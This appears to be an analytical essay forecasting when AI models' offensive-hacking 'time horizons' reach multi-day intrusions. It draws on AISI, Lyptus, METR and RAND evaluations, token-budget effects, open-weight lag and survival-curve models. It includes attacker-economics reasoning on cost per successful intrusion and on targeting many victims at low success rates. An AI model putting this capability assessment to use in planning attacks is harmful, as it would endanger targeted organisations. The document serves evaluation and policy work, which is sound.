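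The studies may also disagree less about the level of time horizons than the table suggests. AISI's 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, corresponds to a 50% horizon of 64 to 96 minutes if METR's usual ratio of four to six holds for hacking tasks. Lyptus's results imply somewhat under two hours for that month, extrapolating back from about three hours in February 2026 at 5.7 months per doubling. With similar token budgets, AISI and Lyptus may thus be within a factor of two of each other, or about five months of progress. Peters is the outlier, with the tightest limits on the models and the least reliable human times.

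A run of new models that fall well below the line at the same budget could undermine the doubling trend. So could a set of longer tasks, timed with real experts, on which success drops much faster than the fitted curves predict. Neither has happened in the three hacking series, but the second has barely been tested, because their longest tasks take 12 to 25 hours and there are few of those.

### A measure policymakers can read

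Peters says the purpose of these trends is "legibility". A policymaker who is told that current models complete a six-minute offensive task half the time will understand roughly what that means. With a doubling time, they can ask when models might manage attacks that take an hour or a day, and what that implies for defence spending and for how quickly software makers should disclose vulnerabilities. The people who produce these trends don't claim to settle how dangerous a model is, and Peters expects more detailed tests to fill in what the trend leaves out.

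The usual alternative is a percentage score, which is harder to interpret and soon reaches its maximum. Peters cites OpenAI's results on its internal set of CTFs, where GPT-5 solved 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% by November. A minister who doesn't know how hard the puzzles are can't tell whether 76% is alarming. The trend also can't be extended, because at that pace the next model would score over 100%. A time horizon has no maximum, although any particular set of tasks can only measure horizons up to some length.

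AISI says it tracks the rate of progress to inform the government's preparations, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses. AISI also argues that human completion times, despite their faults, measure difficulty more objectively than the alternatives. Two teams can time people on the same task and compare results, but a panel's "expert level" rating depends on what the panel means by expert.

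The simplicity of a time horizon also makes it easy to misread. AISI's full statement about Sonnet 4.5 includes the success rate, the token budget and the condition that the tasks resemble those in its suite. The shorthand "AI can do 16-minute hacks" omits most of this. Peters's phrase for the policymaker, that models can "sustain" a six-minute task, could wrongly suggest that they stop working after six minutes.

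Even in the original study, the projection depends on whether a week is counted in working hours or calendar hours. Peters wrote that at a five-month doubling rate the six-minute horizon could reach a full week in a little over five years. At exactly five months per doubling, it would reach a 40-hour working week in 3.6 years and a 168-hour calendar week in 4.5, both sooner than Peters estimated.

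## When the trend would reach multi-day intrusions

The growth formula gives the horizon on a chosen date. Most forecasters want the reverse, the date on which the horizon reaches a chosen length, and they get it by solving the formula for time:

$$M = D \times \log_2\left(\frac{T}{h_0}\right)$$

Here *T* is the threshold in hours of human work, *h*₀ is the best model's horizon at the start, *D* is the doubling time in months and *M* is the number of months until the horizon reaches the threshold. The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to reach the threshold.

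The Lyptus results that Clark quotes give a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A 40-hour working week is 12.5 times as long, so the horizon has to double 3.64 times (the base-2 logarithm of 12.5) to reach it. At 5.7 months per doubling, that takes 20.8 months, until October 2027. The table repeats the calculation for the three thresholds and three doubling times, counting from the start of February 2026.

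| Threshold | Doublings needed | 4.7 months per doubling (AISI, since late 2024) | 5.7 months (Lyptus, since 2024) | 9.8 months (Lyptus, since 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 2.64 | February 2027 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| 40 hours | 3.64 | July 2027 | October 2027 | January 2029 |
| 167 hours | 5.71 | April 2028 | October 2028 | September 2030 |

All nine dates assume a 50% success rate and Lyptus's budget of two million tokens per attempt. The 4.7-month column combines AISI's rate with Lyptus's starting level, which makes sense only if the two sets of tasks measure much the same skills. The 9.8-month column is the least plausible forecast because the oldest models distort the long-run rate. It is more useful for showing what would happen if progress slowed to its long-run average.

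If the horizon reached 20 hours in May 2027, the best model would solve about half of the test tasks that take an expert 20 hours. It would not necessarily succeed in half of real data thefts. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had already completed an attack on one simulated network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours.

The projected dates for 40 and 167 hours extend the trend past the longest tasks in any of the three hacking projects. If the forecast came true in October 2027, confirming it would require a set of week-long hacking tasks and people to time on them. One successful human attempt at a 167-hour task would take an expert a month of work.

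### How much the assumptions matter

The next table changes the assumptions behind the 40-hour date, alone and in combination.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Success rate | Date for 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 hours | 5.7 months | 50% | October 2027 |
| 10.5 hours | 5.7 months | 50% | January 2027 |
| 3.2 hours | 5.7 months | 80% | November 2028 |
| 10.5 hours | 4.7 months | 50% | November 2026 |
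| 3.2 hours | 9.8 months | 80% | December 2030 |

The 10.5-hour horizon also comes from the Lyptus study. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers raised its budget from two million tokens to ten million. That is a gain of 1.76 doublings, or about ten months of progress at Lyptus's rate. The larger budget moves the 20-hour date to July 2026 and the 167-hour date to December 2027, though the doubling time could also be different at ten million tokens. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex were both above Lyptus's fitted lines, so a forecaster who started from the line instead of 3.2 hours would get later dates.

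The doubling time affects distant thresholds most. If it is 9.8 months instead of 4.7, the 20-hour date comes 13 months later and the 167-hour date 29 months later. Which models are included matters much less than which period is used. When AISI leaves out one model, its estimates of the doubling time range from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which puts the 40-hour date between April and August 2027.

The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant, though AISI has already shortened its estimate once. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at 5.7 months, the horizon would reach 40 hours in August 2027, two months earlier than with a constant doubling time, and 167 hours in March 2028, seven months earlier. If each doubling took 10% longer instead, the horizon would reach 40 hours in January 2028 and 167 hours in July 2029.

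To require a success rate *p* other than one half, add a term for the extra doublings:

$$M = D\left[\log_2\left(\frac{T}{h_0}\right) + \frac{1}{b}\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)\right]$$

Here *b* is the slope of the success curve, per doubling of task length. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier, requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 2.31 doublings, or 13 months at Lyptus's rate. This moves the 20-hour date to June 2028 and the 167-hour date to November 2029. That slope is typical of METR's tasks, which are mostly software, and hacking tasks may have a different one. If success on hacking tasks falls more steeply with length, the wait between 50% and 80% is shorter.

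AISI's series allows a rough check, since it measures 80% horizons directly. AISI put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, at 16 minutes. Forty hours is 150 times as long, or 7.23 doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, that takes 34 months, so the trend would reach 40 hours in July 2028, four months before the date from Lyptus's figures. The July date is probably a little late, because AISI doesn't count Sonnet 4.5 among the best hacking models of its time.

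Whether 50% or 80% is the right requirement depends on the attacker. A spy with one target that it badly wants not to alert may want better than 80%. An extortionist can try many organisations and needs only some of the attempts to work. On the same curve, Opus 4.6 had about a 17% chance on a 20-hour task in February 2026, 10% on a 40-hour task and 3% on a 167-hour task. An extortionist who attacked fifty organisations at 10% each would expect to succeed against five. So AI may already be capable enough for some attackers, and October 2027 is when attacks would work more often, not when they would first become possible. But these low percentages are very uncertain. With a slope of 1.0 instead of 0.6, the chance at 40 hours would be 2.5%.

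### What the forecasters projected

Peters projected a time horizon of a full week a little over five years after July 2025, which would be the second half of 2030. At exactly five months per doubling, the horizon would reach 40 hours in February 2029 and 168 hours in December 2029. His timeline implies a doubling time of about 5.8 months if he meant a calendar week, or about seven months if he meant a working week. He may have rounded the rate or allowed some slack.

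His 40-hour date is sixteen months later than the one from Lyptus's figures. His doubling time is shorter, so the delay comes entirely from his lower starting level.

AISI doesn't give a date. It says its evidence cannot show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold, or how the capabilities will carry over to defended real-world systems.

Malo and colleagues published dates for the same working-time thresholds on METR's mostly software tasks. Their recent trend, fitted from 2023, reaches a working week (40 hours) at 50% success around December 2026 and a working month around September 2027. Their longer trend, fitted from 2019, gives November 2027 and November 2028. At 80% success, the working month falls between September 2028 and August 2030, depending on the trend. A forecaster who thinks hacking ability closely follows general software ability might prefer these dates to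 Lyptus's. The recent trend reaches 40 hours ten months earlier than the Lyptus figures because models start from a longer horizon on METR's tasks and the doubling time, 129 days, is shorter.

Malo and colleagues project that the trend will reach a time horizon of one working month between April 2027 and February 2028. They got this range by resampling the models 10,000 times and refitting the line, so it shows how much the date depends on which models are in the data. It leaves out the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks, so the true range must be wider.

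Malo and colleagues also tested how well an earlier forecast would have done by fitting the trend only to models released before coding agents arrived in February 2025. The eight leading models that METR measured afterwards all had longer horizons than this trend predicted. The median was 3.6 times as long, which is 1.85 doublings, or about eight months of progress at the recent rate. Kwa and colleagues' projection also looks too late, since the recent trend now reaches a one-month horizon before the earliest date they gave. The record for software therefore suggests that assuming a constant doubling time is more likely to give dates that are too late than too early. But Malo and colleagues point out that changes in the mix of tasks and in the choice of models could explain some of the gap, and they call their own dates an extrapolation rather than a forecast.

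### When open-weight models would follow

The dates above apply to the best closed models, and open-weight models would follow some months later. Lyptus estimated the lag at 5.7 months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

The two ends of AISI's range come from different tests. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the narrow tasks, and another open model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, was five months behind. On the 20-hour simulated attack, which AISI calls The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's model did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32, then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next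 step or the ability to keep following a long plan, and AISI gives this comparison less weight because it has few simulated networks. Still, the simulated attack is closer to a multi-day intrusion than the narrow tasks are, so seven months seems the safer figure.

Adding four to seven months to the dates in the 5.7-month column of the first table gives dates for open-weight models. They would reach time horizons of 20 hours between September and December 2027, 40 hours between February and May 2028, and 167 hours between February and May 2029.

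This assumes that open models will keep following at the same distance, which AISI does not claim. AISI measured the lag behind closed models that predate the April 2026 jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it says its result does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, is an early test. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that K3 completed the 20-hour attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

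NIST, the US standards agency, found a similar pattern when it tested models on writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. K3 scored 32% to GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never gained control of the target, the most severe outcome, in 41 samples. The most capable models did so in 20 of 41 on average. K3 is clearly better than earlier open models but had not caught up with the closed models of April 2026, so the lag behind those may turn out to be longer than seven months.

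Open models could become useful to attackers before they match closed ones, because they are cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a full attempt at the simulated attack, using 100 million tokens at the developers' advertised prices, costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who pays so little per attempt can accept a low success rate, but repeated attempts won't help if the model always fails at one of the steps.

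The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a forecast by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, that open models would probably have hacking abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports. Astra is a family of OpenAI models, two of which had just taken over a simulated company network with stronger defences than AISI's earlier simulated networks. Haigh based the date on open models lagging by four to six months. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so that lag would mean January to March 2027, though "during 2027" leaves room for a longer one. His threshold is a particular model's performance rather than a number of working hours, so it can't go into the tables above. But if he is right, open models will be able to attempt whole intrusions at least as early as the trend from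 Lyptus's figures implies, and possibly most of a year earlier.

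## The case that the trend lines run behind the models

Some researchers think dates like these are too late. According to The Decoder, the Lyptus team takes the gain from a larger token budget as a sign that it is still underestimating the rate of progress. AISI's researchers think much the same about their own series. They argue that the published curves describe models working on a tight budget, on tasks that nearly all the best models can now solve. A well-funded attacker using the same models could therefore handle much longer tasks than the curves show.

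### What a token cap does to a horizon

An attempt that reaches its token cap counts as a failure, even if the agent was close to a solution, and attempts at long tasks reach the cap most often. AISI's *More compute, more capability* examined the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a person needs, though with a lot of scatter. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. A cap of 2 or 2.5 million tokens therefore removes successes mainly from the longest tasks, which matter most for a strong model's horizon.

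Lyptus and AISI have both measured what happens when the cap rises:

| Model | Success rate | Horizon at the smaller budget | Horizon at the larger budget | Gain per doubling of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex (Lyptus) | 50% | 3.1 hours at 2 million tokens | 10.5 hours at 10 million | 69% |
| one recent model (AISI) | 80% | about 40 minutes at 2.5 million | about 4 hours at 50 million | 51% |
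| the leading models (AISI) | 80% | about 2 hours at 2.5 million | about 14 hours at 50 million | 57% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures, and its three values are close, considering that the two groups used different tasks and success rates. Lyptus's gain is probably a little too high. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary of the study, Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed at 2 million tokens. The model would presumably have solved some of them on a second attempt even without the larger budget.

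*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reports that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. No model completed the 20-hour simulated attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

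Lyptus's projection of a 20-hour horizon in May 2027 assumes a budget of only 2 million tokens, and an attacker has no reason to stop there.

### Why the cap also changes the slope

Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a token cap shortens their measured horizons by a larger factor and makes the doubling time look longer than it is. AISI and Irregular say that until about November 2025 many models stopped making progress early in a long attempt, so a larger budget mostly added cost. These models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake. Models released from that month on could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

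AISI's fitted trend for leading models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. On a logarithmic scale, that divides the doubling time by 1.6. If 4.7 months is still right for the smaller budget, the doubling time at the larger one would be about 2.9 months.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 to see where the newer models' advantage comes from. They used 71 of AISI's hacking tasks, with a cap of 50 million tokens and five attempts per task. Newer models solved more of the hard tasks, solved them more consistently, and used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. All ten models were still improving at the cap, so even results at 50 million tokens understate their abilities.

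The testers told the model whether an answer was correct and let it continue if it was wrong, advantages an attacker may not have. But they used one simple scaffold, and a better one might have raised the scores.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range, instead of at one small budget. The choice of budget affects the best evidence for the steady trend, which is that AISI and METR found nearly the same doubling time, 4.7 months for hacking and 4.2 for software. In McFadyen's study, scores on two software benchmarks rose little with more tokens. On one of them, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 percentage points. If METR's tasks behave similarly, a larger budget would barely change its doubling time, while AISI's would fall to about three months. The two doubling times would then be close partly because of where AISI happened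 to set its token cap.

The larger budget also makes the forecast dates much earlier. If the leading models had an 80% horizon of 14 hours in April 2026, then at 4.7 months per doubling they would reach 40 hours in November 2026 and 167 hours in September 2027. At 2.9 months per doubling, they would reach them in August 2026 and February 2027. The forecast that started from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes put the 40-hour date in July 2028. AISI's suite can't show whether models met the 2026 dates, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours.

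### What a saturated test can measure

The 14-hour figure is longer than any task in the suite, so it depends on the shape of the fitted curve. If a model solves every task, a longer horizon always fits the results better, so the best-fitting horizon is infinite. A few failures on short tasks keep the estimate finite, but they provide little evidence about how the model would do on a 30-hour task.

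AISI said in May 2026 that, without its cap of 2.5 million tokens, models succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon. Even with the cap, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. AISI later got the 14-hour estimate by using a penalised version of the logistic fit, which discourages extreme estimates. With so few failures, the result presumably depends a good deal on the choice of penalty.

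Six tasks are also a small sample. A model that always solved 80% of hacking tasks lasting 8 to 12 hours, and never solved the rest, would solve all six in a random sample 26% of the time (0.8 to the power of 6). At 60%, it would do so about 5% of the time, and at 50%, less than 2%. Mythos Preview's perfect score is therefore good evidence that its 50% horizon was over eight hours, but only weak evidence that its 80% horizon was. Repeating each task doesn't help much, because a model that solves a task once will often solve it every time.

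Saturation can also hide differences between models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. People had argued that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview, but the models' scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks behind that comparison. Newer benchmarks on writing exploits showed a large gap between the two models. The maximum is often below 100%, since some tasks are faulty or impossible. On one exploit benchmark, Epoch AI assumed that 65% of the tasks were solvable, after the benchmark's developers put the figure at 60–70%.

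### Projections against outcomes

The projections start from a model measured in late 2025 or early 2026 and assume that progress continued at the old rate, so later results can be used to check them. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon of 16 minutes would take 4.9 doublings, or 23 months, to reach 8 hours.

| Starting point | Threshold | Projected date | What happened | Tokens in the forecast and in the test |
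|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes at 80%, September 2025 | 2 hours | November 2026 | AISI's fit gave about 2 hours, using models released up to April 2026 | 2.5 million in both |
| 16 minutes at 80%, September 2025 | 8 hours | August 2027 | Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of 8 to 12 hours by May 2026 | 2.5 million in both |
| 3.2 hours at 50%, February 2026 | 20 hours | May 2027 | Mythos Preview completed the 20-hour simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts by May 2026 | 2 million and 100 million |
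| 10.5 hours at 50%, February 2026 | 20 hours | July 2026 | the same 6 of 10 | 10 million and 100 million |

Every projection was two to fifteen months behind the models. Malo and colleagues found the same kind of lag for software. But the four comparisons differ in quality.

The first comparison is the fairest, because it uses the same budget, tasks and success rate for both sides. It puts the models about seven months ahead of the projection. Some of that lead comes from starting with Sonnet 4.5, which was already below the trend line because it was not among the best hacking models of its time.

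The fifteen-month gap in the second row is less reliable because it treats success on six tasks as an 80% horizon of eight hours. AISI's own fit gives roughly two hours, despite a perfect score on tasks at least four times as long. The likely reason is that the fit uses every task in the suite, and AISI says that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly. Failures on those would lower the horizon. Whether models had reached eight hours by spring 2026 therefore depends on whether one means success on the long tasks or the fitted curve. With 50 million tokens the fitted curve also passes eight hours, but Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes came from the small budget, so that comparison would mix two budgets.

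In the last two rows, the starting budget explains most of the lateness. Raising it from 2 million tokens to 10 million brings the projected date forward by ten months, leaving a gap of only two. The test allowed ten times more tokens again, which could easily account for those two months. Lyptus's horizon also comes from many separate problems, while the simulated attack is a single long one. Six successes out of ten is not a firm result either, because a model with a true success rate of 40% would do at least that well about one time in six. The comparison shows that a forecast made at 2 million tokens was a poor guide to what a model could do with 100 million, but it does not show that progress sped up.

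### A single jump or a faster trend

A skeptic can accept that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend line and still keep the old doubling time by treating the result as a one-off jump, which would make every forecast date earlier by the same number of months. But if the doubling time has changed, the error in the old forecasts will keep growing.

Epoch AI's index put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The 7-month estimate matches the like-for-like check above, but the two are not independent, because the index includes AISI's results. A 7-month jump would move Lyptus's 40-hour date from October 2027 to March 2027.

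The index also suggests that the size of a jump depends on which version of a model is tested. An early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, but the version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was much stronger. AISI also tested two versions and got better results from the newer one. Because versions of one model can differ this much, two or three points above a trend line are weak evidence that the slope has changed.

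AISI's steeper line at 50 million tokens supports a faster trend, but this evidence is not independent of Mythos Preview. The hacking data behind AISI's budget comparison run to April 2026, so Mythos Preview alone may account for part of the steepening.

Results from later in 2026 make an isolated jump less likely. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports scores on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the top "Elite" tier, so the test can still measure stronger models. But the hard challenges were evidently no harder for Astra than the medium ones, and the tiers don't correspond to lengths of human time, so the scores can't be turned into a doubling time.

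AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in December both Astra models also took over AISI's hardened simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Sky News that officials had originally expected no model to pass this test until the following year, according to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*.

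AISI wrote that its December results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post. That is fair about the level of capability, but two lower bounds don't determine how fast capability is growing. If a model and its successor both solve every task in a test, the successor could be slightly better or ten times better. The case for a faster trend would be much stronger with several models measured on tasks long enough that all of them sometimes fail.

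### Who pays for the tokens

A single attempt with a larger token budget costs little, though defenders of the capped trend can also point out that a horizon at 50 million tokens describes only attackers who are willing to pay for it. In their joint study, AISI and Irregular report that attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Help Net Security gives a median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra to take over the hardened network, using 73 million tokens, and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. By comparison, 20 hours of an expert's work at $100 an hour would cost $2,000.

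Very long tasks would cost more. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of about $2.30 per million tokens, an attempt using a billion tokens would cost about $2,300. AISI's rule of thumb is that a week of human work takes billions of tokens, so an attempt at a week-long intrusion might cost several thousand dollars. At a 10% success rate, each successful intrusion would cost tens of thousands of dollars. A state could easily afford this, and so could a criminal group that expects a large ransom, but it would deter someone attacking small targets for small sums.

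The best token budget per attempt also depends on how many targets an attacker has. In an illustration by AISI and Irregular, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every attempt used its whole budget, the attacker would use 40 million tokens per success with the small budget and 167 million with the large one. An extortionist with hundreds of possible victims would do better with the small budget, so the capped horizon is more relevant to that attacker, while a spy who wants one particular network needs the large budget.

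For this reason, Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget rises, this cost first falls because more attempts get far enough to succeed. Later it rises because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

Security researcher Sean Heelan had agents write exploits in six scenarios for *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026). GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four. Heelan concluded that the number of tokens a group can use over time, rather than the number of hackers it employs, will soon limit its ability to break into networks and stay there. If he is right, a forecast should specify a token budget as well as a date, because the same model could have a horizon of two hours for one attacker and fourteen hours for another.

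## The case that human solve time misleads for long operations

Every forecast so far, whatever its token budget, measures difficulty in hours of human work. Some researchers doubt that this unit means much for operations that last days. Few people have attempted timed tasks that long, and the recorded times do not all measure the same thing. Forecasters also have to extrapolate beyond the tasks used to fit their curves, and curves that fit the shorter tasks about equally well give very different chances of success on a 40-hour task.

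### What the clocks measured

The best 50% horizon rose from six minutes in Peters's study to about three hours in Lyptus's. Better models can't explain most of a rise that large in about eight months. Much of it must therefore come from recalibration, including new human solve times.

For his longest puzzles, Peters used the fastest team's time, which is shorter than a typical expert's but may still overstate the time spent working. He notes that teams may work on several puzzles in parallel or one after another, so a recorded time can include hours when nobody was working on that puzzle. Idle time probably grows with the length of the task, since hardly anyone takes a break during a ten-minute puzzle, while a team that submitted its answer after 25 hours may well have slept. This error could therefore distort the trend's slope as well as its level.

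Lyptus's human times may contain some of the same errors, because Peters (2025) planned in *Extending cyber task horizons* to reconcile professional estimates with the fastest teams' times where those existed.

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of how unreliable human solve time can be. It tested 12 models on 70 CTFs about attacking AI systems, hosted by the security company dreadnode, and compared their times with those of people who had tried the same challenges. On a challenge called bear4, people took 41.6 hours on average, while the nine models that solved it took between 24 and 84 seconds.

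Bear4 is very unlikely to take a working week of effort, because 148 of the 180 people who tried it succeeded. The average solve time for another challenge was 2,439.9 hours, more than a working year. Most likely, the clock ran from a person's first look at a challenge to their final answer, including days they spent on other things. Dawson and colleagues report that models were over 5,000 times as efficient as people on hard challenges, but much of that ratio may come from idle time.

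Using such solve times to calculate a horizon would produce absurd results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, solved 12 of the 19 challenges that took people more than 40 hours on average at least once in ten attempts. Its 50% horizon on METR's tasks was 59 minutes.

### Tasks that people fail

A task that nearly everyone fails has no reliable human solve time, because METR's procedure averages only the successful attempts. In a trial for AISI, the research organisation RAND asked 157 people to complete three attack chains and gave half of the people access to AI chatbots. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*).

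RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, report that the agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours. The researchers' instructions to the agents contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

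The participants were novices and technically skilled users, some with a security background, rather than experts in attacking systems. Their failures would suggest to someone estimating a horizon that the tasks take more than eight hours, though an expert might have needed only an hour or two. RAND's comparison is therefore good evidence that the choice of people affects the estimate, but weak evidence against measuring tasks by expert time.

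The agents' speed does not affect their horizon, which counts only human time. Some of the agents' times may also make them look faster than they are, because Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time by building on progress that a different model had made on the target.

### Three curves through the same horizon

Even perfect human times would leave open how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Statisticians who study survival describe this with a hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of time, given survival so far. For an agent, the time in question is the human working time that the task represents, and failing means making a mistake that ends the attempt. (An intruder's chance of being caught is a separate hazard.)

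Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, asked why an agent that can do a day's work cannot complete two days' work by doing it twice. If the hazard (the rate of failure) is constant, an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, as with a radioactive substance.

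One would expect a constant hazard if a task is a long series of steps and failing any of them ruins the whole. Intrusions seem to fit that description. Peters suggests that hacking suits agents worse than programming does because one wrong step can ruin an attempt with little feedback, whereas a programmer can usually find and correct the error.

Ord found that this model fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, with one parameter fewer. It implies that an 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratio was a quarter, which was within the margin of error. But Kwa and colleagues found ratios between a quarter and a sixth across models, so the predicted ratio looks too high.

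Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard, or the chance of failing at each moment, change over the course of a task. The hazard falls if the curve's shape parameter κ is below 1, stays constant if κ is 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Every model had a κ below 1, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9, and people were at about 0.37. On this reading, an agent that survives the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail, and a person's chance of failing drops even faster. Stronger models had a lower hazard overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value.

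In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted Hamilton's result and gave up the constant hazard. For a model with a 50% horizon of *h*, the three curves give these chances of success on a task of length *t*:

$$p_{\text{constant}} = 2^{-t/h} \qquad p_{\text{Weibull}} = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}} \qquad p_{\text{logistic}} = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{0.87}}$$

The last is METR's logistic curve with the slope of 0.6 per doubling used earlier, and its exponent of 0.87 is 0.6 divided by ln 2. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 3.2 hours, so *t*/*h* is 12.5 for a 40-hour task. Under a constant hazard, the agent has to survive 12.5 half-lives, and its chance of success is about 0.02%. With a κ of 0.6, 12.5 to the power 0.6 is 4.55, so the chance is 2 to the power −4.55, or about 4%. On the logistic curve, 12.5 to the power 0.87 is about 9, so the chance is 1/(1 + 9),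 or about 10%.

| Human time for the task | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Logistic, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 minutes | 87% | 77% | 80% |
| 3.2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 18% | 30% | 31% |
| 20 hours | 1.3% | 12% | 17% |
| 40 hours | 0.02% | 4% | 10% |
| 167 hours | effectively zero | 0.06% | 3% |

The Weibull and logistic curves are one percentage point apart at 8 hours but differ by a factor of about 50 at 167 hours, so testing tasks of up to a day would do little to settle which is right. With a κ of 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range, the Weibull curve would give only a 0.1% chance of success at 40 hours. Hamilton found that each curve fitted better for seven models, with the logistic slightly ahead overall. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he considers it unknown which is right.

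There is very little data that could separate them. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite at the time took 16 hours or longer, and the three hacking projects also have few long tasks.

The choice of curve matters most for attackers who can tolerate a low success rate. The extortionist with fifty 40-hour targets could expect five successes on the logistic curve and two on the Weibull curve, but would almost certainly have none under a constant hazard.

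It affects forecast dates much less, because the horizon keeps doubling. The next table shows when the best model would reach each success rate on 40-hour tasks, assuming Lyptus's 5.7-month doubling time and no change in the curve's shape.

| Success rate at 40 hours | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Logistic, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | December 2026 | June 2026 | February 2026 |
| 50% | October 2027 | October 2027 | October 2027 |
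| 80% | August 2028 | February 2029 | November 2028 |

The constant-hazard curve is the steepest, so it gives the most pessimistic forecasts for occasional success and the most optimistic for reliable success. Even so, the dates in each row differ by less than a year. The dispute over which curve to use matters little for predicting when a model will become fairly dependable at week-long tasks, but it does matter for estimating what today's models might achieve in thousands of attempts.

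### What repeated attempts can reveal

Hamilton and Ord took the shape of the curve as evidence of what happens during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the shape can't be evidence of this, because the curve compares different tasks and never follows one task as it gets longer. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but its half-life is one hour on half of them and ten hours on the rest. Its average success rate is 41% on four-hour tasks and 29% on eight-hour tasks. If all the tasks had the same half-life, doubling the length would square the success rate, giving 17% at eight hours. The actual rate is higher because almost all the successes at that length come from the easier tasks. The hazard therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each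 task.
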